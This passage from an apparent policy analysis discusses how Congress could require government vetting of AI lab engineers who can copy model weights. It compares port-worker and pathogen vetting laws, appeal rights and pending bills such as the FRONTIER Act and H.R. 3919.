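A deadline for responding to applications would help. Homeland Security must respond to a port worker's initial application within 30 days, though vetting a port worker takes much less work than a full investigation. The pathogen law allows faster review when a laboratory shows good cause. Congress could also copy the port law's escort provision, which lets applicants work in secure areas alongside someone who already has the credential. A lab could then let a new engineer work while awaiting vetting, with a vetted colleague approving anything the engineer did with raw weights.

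Assigning responsibility is harder. If a government-approved engineer stole a model, the FBI could say it had found no match, DCSA could say it had reported the facts, and the sponsor could say it had relied on both. The pathogen law has some of this ambiguity. Laboratories must exclude anyone the Attorney General identifies as a restricted person, but that person must ask the health department for a review, even though the department didn't make the finding. The department does have discretion over suspected foreign agents, so it can fairly be held responsible for those decisions.

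A law on vetting lab staff could therefore require the sponsor to make every decision itself and explain it in writing. The sponsor would then need cleared staff who could read the intelligence reports and question them. CAISI has a small budget and no such staff. If the sponsor simply accepted recommendations from NSA or the FBI, it would take the blame for their judgement without being able to correct it.

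Secret evidence would also complicate appeals. Under the port law, a judge with a clearance can read classified evidence that the worker never sees, and the worker must get an unclassified summary on request. In pathogen cases, a court can examine secret documents and order the government to release them with sensitive details removed or summarised. Neither method gives the person a full chance to answer the evidence, but both are better than a recommendation that no judge examines.

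The judges in the Defense Department's hearing office have the most relevant experience, but they belong to the same department as DCSA, whose findings the engineer might be disputing. The Energy Department's judges would be more clearly separate from DCSA, but they would have to learn a new kind of case.

### The two engineers under such a law

Under this law, the lab would report that both engineers can copy weights, and the sponsor would order the same investigation for each. That access alone would put them in the programme, so the US engineer wouldn't need to be on a classified project and the foreign engineer wouldn't need an exception to a citizenship rule.

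Suppose also that one of them was once paid to consult for the Singapore firm, and an intelligence agency believes a foreign spy service set that firm up. If the US engineer did the consulting, DCSA would find the payments and the agency would supply the warning. The sponsor might then send the engineer a summary saying it had concerns about a past client. The engineer could produce the contract and emails, which might show that the work was innocent and ended years ago. If the sponsor still refused access, the lab would learn only the result, and the engineer could appeal while doing other work.

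The foreign engineer would have the same formal rights but more to lose. The case would probably take longer because of checks abroad. If the lab had no other suitable work and dismissed the engineer, he or she would normally have only a short time under the temporary visa to find another employer, and might have to leave the country before a judge heard the appeal. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the lab to keep the engineer employed until the appeal ended, or by having visa holders' appeals heard first.

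The law wouldn't replace export controls, so a foreign engineer who passed the vetting might still need an export licence. Congress could tell BIS to accept the sponsor's decision, but BIS would still have to consider whether the technology could reach the engineer's home country.

### What Congress is considering in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act would not set up vetting for lab staff. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office covers all nine sections and doesn't mention personnel vetting.

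The bill would require large developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or changes, and to report unauthorised access within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the minimum requirements for those plans. The under secretary might be able to require labs to screen staff who handle weights, although the relevant clause refers only to "cybersecurity". The labs would still do the screening themselves, because the bill doesn't provide access to government files for that purpose. Its main fee clause covers the cost of registering developers, not background checks.

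This under secretary would be an obvious candidate for the civilian sponsor if Congress added the missing clauses, but the office would have a thin legal basis. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for establishing the office in a single line among the definitions. That line says the Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary and doesn't mention Senate confirmation.

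Making this office the sponsor would also give one department power over both AI models and the lab staff who build them. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could challenge the order at a hearing and then in court, which is far more protection than it has against NSA's classified assessments. But a lab disputing an order might still worry about its engineers' pending vetting cases.

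A separate text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation under a different Commerce under secretary, the one for standards and innovation. If both bills passed, Congress would have to specify which under secretary was responsible for vetting.

One bill, Representative LaHood's H.R. 3919, does mention personnel vetting. It would have NSA's AI Security Center write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft, according to PolicyRisk's *HR3919*. As part of this, the center would analyse a hypothetical government project to build AI in a highly secure setting, including "personnel vetting and security clearance adjudication", according to the text reproduced on Congress.wiki. The center would only study vetting, and the bill would not give it the power to investigate anyone at a private lab.

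Congress could put a vetting law in the annual defence bill, which it nearly always passes. This year's negotiations have centred on chips. In October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties responded by trying to add stricter controls on chip sales to the bill. The allegation could equally have prompted a debate about vetting people at AI companies. A law covering only those who can copy model weights would miss a chief executive whom a foreign service had targeted. The Senate's intelligence bill would help labs through threat briefings and a pilot for people who already hold clearances.

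A vetting law would probably have to pass through several committees, because different ones oversee Commerce, DCSA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Obernolte and Trahan faced this problem with their original 269-page AI draft, which could have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

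The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. From January they can decide which bills get hearings, but they will lack the 60 votes that most Senate bills need and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump has dismissed calls for strong AI regulation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*), but he might accept a vetting law, since his own memorandum offers labs that kind of help. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for laws on frontier models and national security, but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

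Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The new version would expand incident reporting and add rules for AI systems that help build their successors. If the current bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will expire and she will have to reintroduce it. She could add the vetting clauses then, though none of the changes Politico described concerns vetting.
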